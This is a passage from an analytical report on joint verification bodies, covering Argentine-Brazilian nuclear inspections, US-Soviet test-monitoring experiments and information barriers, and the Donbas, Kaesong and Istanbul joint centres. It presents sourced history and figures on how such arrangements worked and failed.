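That agreement also counts against crediting democracy for the cooperation, because generals governed both countries when they signed it. The same military governments had settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979. Spektor argues that they cooperated partly to resist pressure from the United States, which was trying to stop suppliers from selling them sensitive technology. Each saw American policy as a greater threat than the other's nuclear programme, according to Americas Quarterly.

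The return of civilian government, in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, probably better explains why cooperation went so much further. Civilian presidents wanted to control their armed forces and end their countries' isolation. They also faced debt and soaring inflation, which made secret nuclear programmes hard to afford and foreign sanctions more costly.

Argentina and Brazil may have had no nuclear rivalry to end. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), which brought former participants together to compare their memories with the evidence, concluded that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. People who helped to make peace may play down old fears when they look back, and a secret Brazilian study from the early 1980s warned that Argentina could build a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. But Brazilian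 intelligence officers in Buenos Aires concluded in 1982 that Argentina was not building one. The two militaries seem to have watched each other closely without becoming frightened enough to start an arms race.

Trust therefore came mostly before the joint agency, so the case is weak evidence that shared inspection can create trust between countries that fear an attack from each other. ABACC turned the goodwill of a few leaders into a routine that did not depend on them. It also gave both countries an acceptable way to admit IAEA inspectors while they still objected to the NPT, which Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

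Inspections have continued despite bad relations between presidents. Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil were openly hostile to each other in 2024, yet ABACC completed its full inspection plan that year. Neither country feared a war with the other, though, so the agency has not had to operate during a military crisis.

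## Joint nuclear test measurements and warhead experiments

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check uranium in each other's countries using methods both governments have accepted. In the 1980s, however, the American and Soviet governments had no agreed way to measure a nuclear explosion or to tell whether a ship carried a nuclear warhead. American and Soviet scientists tested possible methods together at nuclear test sites, on a Soviet cruiser and later in weapons laboratories.

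### Seismic stations near the test sites

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than 11 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1986 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, though both had said they would keep to the limit. The Reagan administration suspected the Soviets of exceeding it and wanted better ways to measure large tests. The Soviet government wanted to ban all tests, but American opponents said nobody could verify a ban.

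The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, wanted to show that seismologists could verify a test ban. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The first opened on 9 July, near the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes a plan in which Soviet staff would live at the stations and run them continuously, while visiting Americans would stay at the network's headquarters. The most sensitive instruments would sit in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface.

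The US government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American device for measuring large explosions. The Soviets did not accept the offer. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) accused the administration of using the visas to push its own priority, stricter checks on the 150-kiloton limit. The Nevada stations opened in April 1988.

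In 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons beside the Soviet test site. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 10-ton blast, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. But detecting a small explosion is easier than proving it was nuclear, since quarry blasts produce similar signals. A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Expert estimates of the smallest test that a network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. Whether a government found a ban acceptable therefore depended partly on how much it feared small secret tests.

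In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with breaking the deadlock in the test talks and showing that the accusations of Soviet cheating were mistaken. But in March 1987, eight months after the first station opened, the U.S. administration still told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

### Two ways to measure an explosion

Seismologists estimate a test's yield, or explosive force, from a distance by measuring the size of its seismic waves and correcting for how far they have travelled. This gives a magnitude, which they convert into kilotons using a curve based on explosions of known yield. The usual curve came from American and French tests and suited Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The cold, solid rock under Semipalatinsk transmits waves better, so the curve overestimated the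 yields of Soviet tests there.

This could produce a large error. Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield by a factor of:

10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.5

A legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal one of about 250 kilotons.

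Correcting for the rock still leaves random error. The US government put the uncertainty for Soviet tests at a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons very probably had a true yield between 75 and 300. Seismologists thought better methods and a few calibration explosions could reduce the factor to about 1.3, or a range of 115 to 195. On some estimates, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

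CORRTEX works much closer to the bomb. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled parallel to the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it. Instruments on the surface send electrical pulses down the cable and time their reflections from the short circuit, which shows how quickly the shock wave is spreading. As Lamb explains, a larger explosion produces a faster initial shock wave. Analysts calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

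CORRTEX avoids the uncertainty that geology adds to distant seismic measurements, but it requires foreign equipment at the test site and advance notice of the test, so it cannot detect secret tests. It suited the Reagan administration's aim of checking a limit on declared explosions. Seismic stations could also help verify the total ban that the Soviet Union wanted, so agreeing on an instrument partly meant agreeing on which treaty to verify.

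### The Joint Verification Experiment

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a joint experiment, according to a White House announcement in the Reagan Library (1988). Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it. *JVE at Nevada Test Site* records that Soviet visitors toured a CORRTEX trailer in Nevada the following January. By June, the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*.

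The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever* describes how seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room 30 miles away, while Siegfried Hecker, director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, worried that the bomb might fizzle in front of them. The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

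Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, put the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons by combining two kinds of seismic wave. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the true yield would very probably have been between 87 and 147 kilotons, with the upper end just inside the treaty limit. With a factor of two, the range would have reached 226 kilotons, so a suspicious government could still have alleged a violation. Close-up measurements could help narrow the range for later tests by giving seismologists an explosion of known size at the Soviet site.

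The White House, by contrast, had said on the day of the Soviet explosion that the experiments showed CORRTEX, "our preferred method", to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It expected the Soviets to accept the method's routine use.

The experiment gave negotiators in Geneva a method and working procedures that both sides had tried. They completed a new verification protocol, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Paine and Cochran recall in *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do* that during the Senate proceedings that autumn, the George H. W. Bush administration insisted on "validated data", data that Americans had collected or confirmed themselves. But the Soviet Union held its last nuclear test that October, before the treaty came into force in December, so American teams never used the cable on a Soviet test under the ratified treaty.

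Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*. But in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, who took part in the negotiations for the American side, recalls friction among the site's workers and intelligence agents in both delegations. The contacts proved useful later, when the two countries drew on the experiment to set up exchanges on warhead safety.

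### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

Sea-launched cruise missiles were a major obstacle in the START talks, because the nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. On 5 July 1989 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy tested seven radiation detectors on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile aboard. According to a second-hand account from Thomas Cochran, who organised the American team, Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory, objected strenuously, but Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide the warhead (Cochran 2011, *The Black Sea Experiment*).

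The Americans placed a germanium detector on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. It counted 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on an adjacent empty tube and 11 on the deck 27 metres away. The energies of the gamma rays revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) estimated that the detector could have identified these materials from up to about 4 metres away, so inspectors would have to get that close.

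A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter did better at a distance, picking up the warhead from about 70 metres. The detector was part of a system that *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) calls "Sovietnik". Cochran learned months later that the Soviets used such helicopters to spy on American ships. Two other Soviet instruments missed the warhead, including one on a vessel alongside the *Slava* that could not distinguish it from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel.

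The two teams agreed that the detectors could find an unshielded warhead in its normal place, but that shielding or a nearby reactor could make a warhead almost impossible to detect. A positive reading was therefore good evidence that a ship carried a warhead, while a negative reading was weak evidence that it did not. In July 2026, Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* discussed the experiment again in connection with how to detect a warhead inside a satellite.

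The scientists disagreed about how much the readings revealed. A KGB officer was there to enforce a 10-minute limit, but the Americans collected data for about 24 minutes by adding time for setup and calibration. They concluded that such short measurements could not reveal the warhead's design, but the Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, then compared the readings with known American designs. Cochran was told that they had worked out the general type of warhead, and he considered this harmless to Soviet security.

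The experiment had little visible effect on American policy. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected a proposal to move short-range nuclear weapons from ships to storage on land. He cited the lack of effective verification, the navy's operating procedures, and the danger that reloading the weapons in a crisis could alarm others. Bush nevertheless announced in September 1991 that the United States would remove these weapons from its surface ships. Gorbachev made a similar pledge a week later, and neither pledge required inspections.

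Detectors had not improved much in those two years, but the Soviet Union was falling apart. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, cited its collapsing economy and freer public debate as reasons to expect compliance. Paine and Cochran point out that the same administration had demanded validated data on nuclear tests only a year earlier. Paine and Cochran were campaigning for warhead inspections, but the contrast supports their view that American demands for verification depended partly on whether the government wanted the agreement.

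### The laboratory exchanges

Cochran and Paine (1992) told the Senate that for most of 1991 the US Energy Department had tried to keep its weapons scientists away from unofficial workshops with Soviet experts. The department's attitude changed as the Soviet Union dissolved. According to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, at a Los Alamos meeting in December 1992 a senior Russian weapons scientist, Rady Ilkaev, proposed direct, unclassified talks on warhead safety. The US and Russian governments signed an agreement on such exchanges two years later.

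The laboratories also studied how one country could check that the other was dismantling warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (Barth, 1999) reports that they had signed 36 contracts for this work by mid-1999. *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material* (Bukharin) describes a Russian method for destroying warhead parts whose shape is secret. A high-pressure water jet cuts up the part behind a screen, along with a plain metal plate placed behind the part, and inspectors see only the plate.

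The two governments had also begun talks on monitoring warhead dismantlement, but Russia broke them off in 1995, saying it needed to review its policy. The laboratories could continue because their work was unclassified and committed nobody to inspections. But this meant they were developing tools for an agreement nobody was negotiating. Barth cites analysts who thought the technology was ready and the main obstacle was political. The two governments had not decided which warheads an agreement would cover.

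Laboratory contacts dwindled in the 2000s, and most of the rest ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Secrecy had limited the contacts from the start. For example, Russian law classified the mix of isotopes in Russia's weapons plutonium, information the United States had made public about its own plutonium in 1964.

### How an information barrier works

The laboratories' most ambitious answer to the secrecy problem was the information barrier. On 16 August 2000 American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. They worked through these steps:

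1. They left the machine open and measured two unclassified plutonium samples, so that the Russians could check that it worked.
2. They switched the machine to secure mode and measured the pit.
3. The detectors recorded the pit's gamma rays and neutrons. A shielded computer used these secret readings to test for six properties.
4. An electronic barrier blocked the readings and let through only a yes or no for each property.
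5. The Russians picked one of the unclassified samples, and the Americans measured it again in secure mode to show that the answers were consistent.
6. The Americans showed that the machine would shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

| Property | Condition for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma rays clearly above background |
| Weapons-grade isotopes | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
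| Mass | More than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Absence of oxide | Less than 10% plutonium oxide |
| Age | Plutonium last purified before 1997 |
| Symmetry | Neutron readings around the object within 15% of their average |

The thresholds were chosen to protect secrets too. The United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams, so a "yes" on the mass threshold revealed nothing new. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the test confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

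But a pass does not prove that an object came from a warhead. A country could cast a plain ball of old weapons-grade plutonium that met all six conditions and keep its real pits. Comparing each object's radiation with that of a known warhead would be stricter. One American system could detect differences of about 4% in the amount of nuclear material. But inspectors would first have to confirm that the reference warhead was genuine, and someone would have to store its secret measurements securely.

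### Who builds the machine?

An information barrier has to hide the measurement from inspectors while convincing them that the answer comes from that measurement. MacArthur (2000) calls the second task the "authentication problem" in *Information Barriers*. The two requirements conflict because a machine that nobody can open protects secrets well but is hard to check.

Inspectors may fear that a machine built by the host has a hidden switch that turns a "no" into a "yes", while the host may fear that one built by the inspectors has a hidden recorder. Inspectors might distrust even a machine they built themselves, because the host would probably insist on examining it alone before letting it near a warhead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes developing verification technology for AI agreements, which could face the same problem of mutual distrust.

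Bukharin lists partial remedies. Designers can use simple parts and software short enough to check line by line. Both sides can test the machine on unclassified samples, then lock it away under two keys so that neither side can open it alone. But a hidden switch could stay off during the tests and turn on only for the real measurement.

Choosing machines at random would make cheating riskier. The host could supply ten supposedly identical machines, and the inspectors would pick one to use and others to take apart. They would have a 10% chance of using a single rigged machine, but if the host had rigged all ten, they could discover the fraud by dismantling any of the others, provided they could recognise the tampering. They could not take apart the machine they had used, because the host would fear that it retained secrets.

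Russian and American scientists worked on these designs together. *Information Barrier Technology For Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, by Voznyuk, Charles and colleagues, describes a study by a Russian weapons laboratory under an American contract. Joint design lets both sides object early, but each must still trust the parts and the finished machine.

The two sides would also need to decide in advance what a "no" would mean. It could indicate a fake warhead, a faulty detector or a genuine warhead of an unusual design, and the barrier would hide the readings that could distinguish these explanations. The host could offer another test or reveal more data, but it might refuse for honest reasons. The inspecting government would then have to decide whether to treat the result as a violation, even if both sides agreed the machine had worked correctly.

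## Joint centres in Donbas, Kaesong and Istanbul

The Soviet and American scientists aboard the *Slava* came from countries at peace. In Donbas, eastern Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian officers shared a telephone room from 2014 to 2017 while gunners on both sides of the front line kept firing. North and South Korea, which never signed a peace treaty after the war of 1950–53, opened a shared office at Kaesong in 2018. In August 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors began searching grain ships together near Istanbul.

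None of these centres lasted four years. The Istanbul centre left by far the best records, which suggest that a party can do more damage by staying in a joint body than by leaving it.

### The telephone room in Donbas

Ukraine and Russia set up the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination in September 2014, three weeks after the first ceasefire agreement between Ukraine and Russian-backed armed groups. Its job was to make the ceasefire hold, although the ceasefire text did not mention it. A Russian general and a Ukrainian general ran the centre from a sanatorium in Soledar, a town under Ukrainian government control.

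Hromadske's *This is What Russia Withdrawing from Ukraine Ceasefire Coordination Means* describes how Russian and Ukrainian officers staffed the telephones day and night. When one side reported shelling, the other side's officer called the place it seemed to be coming from. Sometimes the firing stopped, but it could take dozens of calls, and the duty officers sometimes had to bring in the generals.

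General Borys Kremenetsky, who then led the Ukrainian side, said in October 2016 that these joint efforts could stop 70% of the shelling. There was no agreed record to check his estimate against, because the two sides had stopped keeping a joint log of ceasefire violations in April 2015. When Russia left, the UK's Foreign & Commonwealth Office credited the centre with helping to arrange numerous local ceasefires.

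The evidence is firmer for the centre's work with repair crews, who needed both sides to hold their fire. On 14 December 2017, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) watched four workers mend eight damaged sections of a power line in Avdiivka, a repair the centre had coordinated. That afternoon the monitors saw lights on in the town. The centre was also coordinating repairs around a pumping station that had been without power since 5 December. The station was on government territory but supplied part of the city of Luhansk, across the line, so people on both sides needed the repair.

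Mine clearance, which the centre was supposed to coordinate, went less well. On the same day, mines or the fear of them kept the monitors off a bridge and several roads. At one of these places, a Ukrainian officer from the centre did not know whether anyone was clearing mines there.

Life in the sanatorium was strained. The Russians were unarmed, and armed Ukrainians escorted them. The two groups ate at different times and followed rules about which staircases to use, which Kremenetsky said were meant to avoid conflicts. Yuri Ostakh, who led the Ukrainian side when the Russians left, said there had been no conflicts in the dining hall, but this is weak evidence of good relations if the two groups never ate together.

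### Was Russia a mediator or a party?

Russia presented itself as a mediator between Ukraine and the self-declared "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk. Ukraine saw Russia as its real opponent and refused to treat the republics as a party to the conflict. Years later, a Ukrainian delegate was still complaining about Russia's claim to be a "mediator" (Ukrinform, *Russia unwilling to move TCG venue to Istanbul*). The centre's staffing did not settle whether Russia was a mediator or a party to the conflict. Russian officers served there, while people from the republics could visit the duty room only as observers.

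But the telephone system worked only if a Russian officer could persuade the armed groups to stop shooting. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center argued that the centre was useful only because of this direct influence. Every successful call was awkward for Moscow because it suggested such influence, though it didn't prove that Russian officers commanded the gunners, since a trusted mediator might also get them to stop. The OSCE report gives a small example of how close the relationship was. A Russian officer from the centre passed his phone to monitors who were handing out leaflets to children in Dokuchaievsk. A woman on the line, who said she worked for the local administration, told the monitors they needed permission from the Donetsk republic.

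Russia announced its withdrawal by letter in mid-December 2017, and 75 Russian soldiers left Soledar on the 19th. Russia's foreign ministry accused Ukraine of deliberately creating "a tense moral and psychological situation" for them. It also objected to a new rule requiring Russians to give biometric data at the Ukrainian border. Pro-Russian channels circulated what they said was a Ukrainian order limiting the Russians' smoking breaks to ten minutes each and banning smoking after 10 p.m.

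Vadym Chernysh, the Ukrainian minister for the occupied territories, thought these complaints were a pretext. He said Moscow wanted to make Kyiv deal directly with the armed groups, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *By withdrawing from JCCC, Russia trying to force Ukraine into dialogue*. When monitors rang two of the centre's duty phones on 18 December, people from the Donetsk republic's "ministry of emergency situations" answered, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE confirms withdrawal of Russian officers from JCCC*. Two years later, Ukrinform's *SMM sees members of armed formations with 'JCCC' armbands in Zolote* reported that monitors had seen members of the armed groups wearing the centre's armbands. Anyone in Kyiv who wanted to use the old system would have had to talk to the armed groups, which fits Chernysh's explanation but doesn't establish Moscow's motive.

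President Petro Poroshenko proposed adding German and French officers. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center noted that he had not explained how they would coordinate a ceasefire on the other side of the line. The German and French officers would have been more neutral than the Russians, but the gunners would have had less reason to listen to them.

Both governments said the shelling got worse after the Russians left, and each blamed the other. Russia's envoy to the OSCE accused Ukraine of using the withdrawal as an excuse to fire more, in TASS's *Kiev uses withdrawal of Russian monitors as pretext to shell Donbass*. Hromadske and the Ukraine Crisis Media Center both cited a statement by the OSCE's chief monitor that shelling had reached its highest level since February. His figure covered 11 to 17 December, and the Russians did not leave until the 19th. Some may have stopped work earlier, but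 the fighting had begun to worsen before they left. Daily counts also varied widely. In Luhansk region, the monitors recorded almost 1,100 explosions in one reporting period and 28 in the next. These figures make it very hard to tell how much shelling the centre prevented.

### Two floors apart at Kaesong

The Korean office had a much vaguer job than the Donbas centre. South Korean President Moon Jae-in and North Korean leader Kim Jong-un agreed to create it at their April 2018 summit, and it opened on 14 September in Kaesong, just inside North Korea. It was meant to be a permanent channel for talks about relations between the two countries. Until then, they had exchanged messages mainly by telephone and fax. DW's *North Korea and South Korea open joint liaison office* reported that each side expected to send about 20 officials.

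At the Kaesong liaison office, South Korean staff worked on the second floor and North Korean staff on the fourth, and they shared a conference room, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kaesong Inter-Korean Joint Liaison Office Horribly Blown Up*. One side called the other at nine each morning to start the day's work and again at five to end it, and the two directors were to meet once a week.

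North and South Korean officials at the Kaesong liaison office met often at first. South Korea's unification ministry counted 285 meetings in the first 100 days, or 2.9 a day, NK News reported. Oh's *Two Koreas in 24-hour communication at joint liaison office* reports that the South's deputy head of the office said after a month that there was no point in keeping count. The total is of limited use because it included consultations scheduled twice a day, which could account for up to 200 of the 285 meetings.

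The rest included talks on forestry, sport, health care and telecommunications. The forestry talks produced a joint press release in October 2018, which the South's Ministry of Unification lists. These subjects were useful, but neither government's security depended on them. Kim was negotiating with Donald Trump over nuclear weapons and sanctions, and their Hanoi summit collapsed in February 2019.

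The directors held no more weekly meetings after that month. In March the North withdrew its staff without warning, which critics took as a protest against new American sanctions, according to The Korea Times (2019). Routine contact resumed, but in September the South marked the office's first anniversary alone. *A Tempestuous Summer* (2020) dates the North's loss of interest in the South's proposals to late 2018, before the Hanoi summit, so the summit's failure may have ended a relationship that was already cooling.

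The South's staff went home in January 2020 because of the coronavirus, and the two sides then kept in touch only by telephone. In June Kim Yo-jong, Kim Jong-un's sister, threatened to close the office over leaflets that activists in the South were sending across the border. The North did not answer the South's call on the morning of 8 June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Communication Office Closure After 1 Year 9 Months*. Five days later Kim Yo-jong said the South would soon see the office collapse. The North blew it up at 2:50 p.m. on 16 June, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020).

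The Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Inter-Korean Communication Cutoff* found that a year after the cutoff, South Korea was still calling every morning at nine and getting no answer.

### One ship through the Istanbul centre

The Istanbul centre's task, searching ships, was easy to count. Russia's invasion had stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports in February 2022. On 22 July, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye agreed to allow exports of grain, other food and fertiliser from three of those ports. The *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* bound the parties not to attack the ships or the ports. In return, mixed teams would search every ship in both directions for unauthorised cargo and people. The agreement ran for 120 days and would renew automatically unless a party objected.

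The Turkish defence ministry provided the building for the Istanbul centre. Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN each had a delegation there, and the four made decisions jointly, according to Richards in *The UN staff helping Ukraine feed the world*. The UN also supplied the secretariat and brought the other three delegations together every day.

The *Tzarevich*, about 200 metres long, carried 10,000 tonnes of sunflower meal from Chornomorsk to Varna in Bulgaria that autumn. The Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* required such a ship to send the Ukrainian port authorities a form with its crew, cargo and itinerary at least 44 hours before reaching the inspection area off Istanbul. The Ukrainians passed the details to the centre, where the parties decided whether to register the ship. A mixed team then boarded it to confirm that its holds were empty.

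Once cleared, a ship could sail north through a corridor 111 nautical miles long and 3 wide. The centre told each delegation where the ship was, and the delegations told their armed forces. No warship, military aircraft or drone could come within 10 nautical miles of the ship on the high seas. After loading, the ship needed the centre's approval to leave port, then sailed back to Turkish waters for a second search.

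The *Tzarevich* waited there for more than ten days. When the inspectors came, Tanis followed them up a 40-foot rope ladder (*What the inspection of a ship taught us about the deal*, 2022). They began with the paperwork in the captain's office. A Russian inspector checked the crew's identity papers against a list while the sailors queued in a narrow passage. According to NPR's *Photos* (2022), if even the smallest detail was wrong, the ship had to wait until the crew corrected it.

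The team's inspection included the bridge, the cabins, the galley and the ballast tanks. The Russian inspector waded into the sunflower meal to take a sample while a UN inspector photographed the scene. Everyone then returned to the captain's office to go through the checklist, and the ship was free to go. Its captain, Edmon Seropyan, expected to reach Varna the next day, a month and a day after setting out. Varna is on the Black Sea, like Chornomorsk, so the ship had gone to Istanbul only for the inspection.

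NPR found the mood on board professional and collegial, but it could not name or photograph the Russian and Ukrainian inspectors because hardliners in both countries objected to the enemies working together at all. Turkish sources had hoped that officials who worked and ate together would build confidence between the two countries, according to TRT World's *Istanbul-based centre for Ukrainian grain exports a lifeline to humanity*. The inspectors seem to have got on better than the officers at Soledar, but there is no sign that this influenced either government.

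### What the monthly figures show

In just under a year, the 1,003 voyages the centre allowed carried 32.8 million tonnes of food from the three ports to 45 countries. The table uses monthly figures from two UN (2023) updates. The last column divides the tonnage by the number of departures.

| Month | Inspections a day | Ships leaving Ukraine | Million tonnes exported | Average tonnes per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
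| August 2022 | 4.1 | 63 | 1.57 | 25,000 |
| September | 10.4 | 178 | 3.91 | 22,000 |
| October | 10.6 | 180 | 4.24 | 24,000 |
| November | 7.3 | 85 | 2.61 | 31,000 |
| December | 6.5 | 106 | 3.74 | 35,000 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 3.02 | 39,000 |
| February | 5.3 | 83 | 3.39 | 41,000 |
| March | 5.6 | 88 | 3.93 | 45,000 |
| April | 4.0 | 64 | 2.79 | 44,000 |
| May | 3.1 | 33 | 1.33 | 40,000 |
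| June | 2.0 | 38 | 2.02 | 53,000 |
| July (to the 14th) | 0.8 | 7 | 0.25 | 36,000 |

Between October and March, daily inspections fell by almost half, but exports fell by only 7%. Shippers made up for the shortage of inspections by using bigger ships, which needed only one inspection each way, just like small ones, and the average cargo nearly doubled. This stopped working in the spring, when Russia began withholding approval from ships before the inspectors saw them.

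### Leaving in October, staying in May

Russia had earlier suspended its part in the agreement, at the end of October 2022, after an attack on its Black Sea fleet. The UN and Türkiye carried on without it and inspected dozens of ships already waiting off Istanbul (Tanis, 2022). Russian and Ukrainian inspectors both stayed away. New ships could not set out for Ukraine, which caused a short delay. Russia returned within days, after receiving a written assurance from Ukraine that nobody would use the corridor for military purposes.

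The 2023 slowdown was much more damaging, and Russia caused it without withdrawing from the centre. Moscow wanted to resume exports of ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser, through a pipeline from the Russian city of Togliatti to the Ukrainian port of Pivdennyi. The agreement covered ammonia, but the war had stopped the pipeline and none had been shipped. According to a June statement by the UN (2023), Russia told the centre it would limit ship registrations for Pivdennyi until ammonia exports resumed. The port had handled more than a third of the exports, but no ship reached it after 2 May.

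The restrictions then spread. On 30 and 31 May, Russia registered only one incoming ship, while the other delegations had approved ten, according to the Ukrainian infrastructure ministry, cited in UkrAgroConsult's *Russia demands resumption of ammonia transit through Ukraine to unblock "grain corridor"*. The UN (2023) recorded eight days in the first half of June when the parties could not agree to register new ships, and no inspections from 1 to 4 June. The centre approved its last new ship on 27 June.

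Inspections were getting slower too. An average search took 2 hours 32 minutes in March and 4 hours 12 minutes in early July. The centre also went from three inspection teams to two in late May. But the figures suggest that slow searches were not the main problem by the end. In March the teams completed 174 inspections, and in the first 14 days of July they completed 11:

174 × 2.53 hours ÷ 31 days ≈ 14.2 hours of inspection a day

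11 × 4.2 hours ÷ 14 days ≈ 3.3 hours of inspection a day

Two teams working as hard as the three had in March would have done about 9.5 hours of inspections a day. Even at July's slow pace, they could have cleared about 2.3 ships a day in that time, nearly three times as many as they did, but they had too few approved ships to inspect.

Slow inspections are still a useful means of pressure because it is hard to prove that the delay is deliberate. An inspector who spends an extra hour in the ballast tanks may be obstructing the ship or just being thorough. Ukraine accused Russia of deliberate obstruction. The UN published the longer inspection times without saying who was responsible, although it did name Russia when describing the limits on Pivdennyi. Refusing to register a ship is more effective but easier for others to see.

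Each day's delay cost shipowners and Ukrainian exporters far more than it cost Russia. UkrAgroConsult's *Russia has blocked registration of incoming fleet to all Ukrainian ports* reports a statement by Ukraine's ministry that 50 ships were waiting, some for more than three months, and that losses exceeded $1 billion. The ministry is an interested party, though the UN also reported long waits. The pressure did not get Russia its ammonia exports. The pipeline was damaged in early June, and no ammonia had been shipped when the agreement expired on 17 July.

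### What each side lost by leaving

Russia lost much more by its first exit from the Istanbul agreement than by its second. In October 2022 it gave up its place on the inspection teams while ships kept moving, so it could no longer check for itself whether they carried weapons. By July 2023 Russia had already stopped most of the trade from within the agreement, and only one ship, loading in Odesa, was left in the system. Russia therefore gave up little by letting the agreement lapse.

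North Korea had even less to lose at Kaesong when it blew up the building as a very public protest. The South owned the building, the directors had not met for over a year, and the talks had stopped. By late 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily, the North was clearing away the ruins and using the factories of about 30 Southern companies nearby without permission.

The Donbas centre is harder to judge. Russia lost a channel to Ukrainian officers, but the armed groups still had the telephones. If Chernysh was right about Moscow's motives, it may have thought it was gaining something by leaving. But within days of the departure, Vladimir Putin discussed going back with Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, though his spokesman said Kyiv would first have to stop its "provocative actions". People who depended on the repair crews and the monitors' safe routes had more to lose than either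 government.

Third parties made the biggest difference in Istanbul, where the UN and Türkiye had their own inspectors and could keep working for a few days without the Russians. The OSCE monitors in Donbas could watch repairs and report explosions, but they did not run the telephone room and could not take it over. Kaesong had no third party. Even in Istanbul, the UN and Türkiye could inspect a ship but could not protect it from the Russian navy.

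The Istanbul centre's narrow task also made obstruction easier to see. The UN could publish the number of inspections and departures, so traders and governments saw the slowdown as it happened. A fall in the number of helpful telephone calls at Soledar would have been much easier to hide. But publicity did not stop the obstruction. The UN called the situation "very serious" on 1 June, and approvals ended before the end of the month.

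### Did the centres only reflect political will?

A sceptic could argue that joint staffing made no difference, because these centres worked when governments wanted them to and stopped when they didn't. The Istanbul figures give this view some support. The teams inspected more than ten ships a day in October and fewer than one in the following July, although neither the basic agreement nor the inspectors' ability to search a ship had changed.

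The view is also circular if the only evidence of political will is the number of ships getting through, because political will then explains every rise and fall by definition. The view needs testing against periods when there is separate evidence of what the governments wanted.

The best such period is the suspension of October 2022. Russia had openly withdrawn its cooperation, but other staff at the centre were able to inspect the ships already in the queue, and did so. The outcome for those ships therefore depended on the centre's staffing as well as on Russia's attitude.

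Inspection capacity also mattered. On 24 October, when inspections were near their peak, 113 ships were registered for inspection and another 60 were waiting to join, according to the UN (2022). Xinhua's *Joint inspection teams work in concord to speed up grain export* reported that month that four or five teams were usually at work. Kaikoumu's *Joint Coordination Centre for the Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2023) notes that there were only three from November, and in December the International Chamber of Shipping's *Inspection challenges at Black Sea Grain Corridor* (2022) still attributed the delays to limited inspection resources. More inspectors would probably have moved more grain, even without more goodwill between the parties. But one of the parties may have wanted fewer teams, in which case the shortage was also political.

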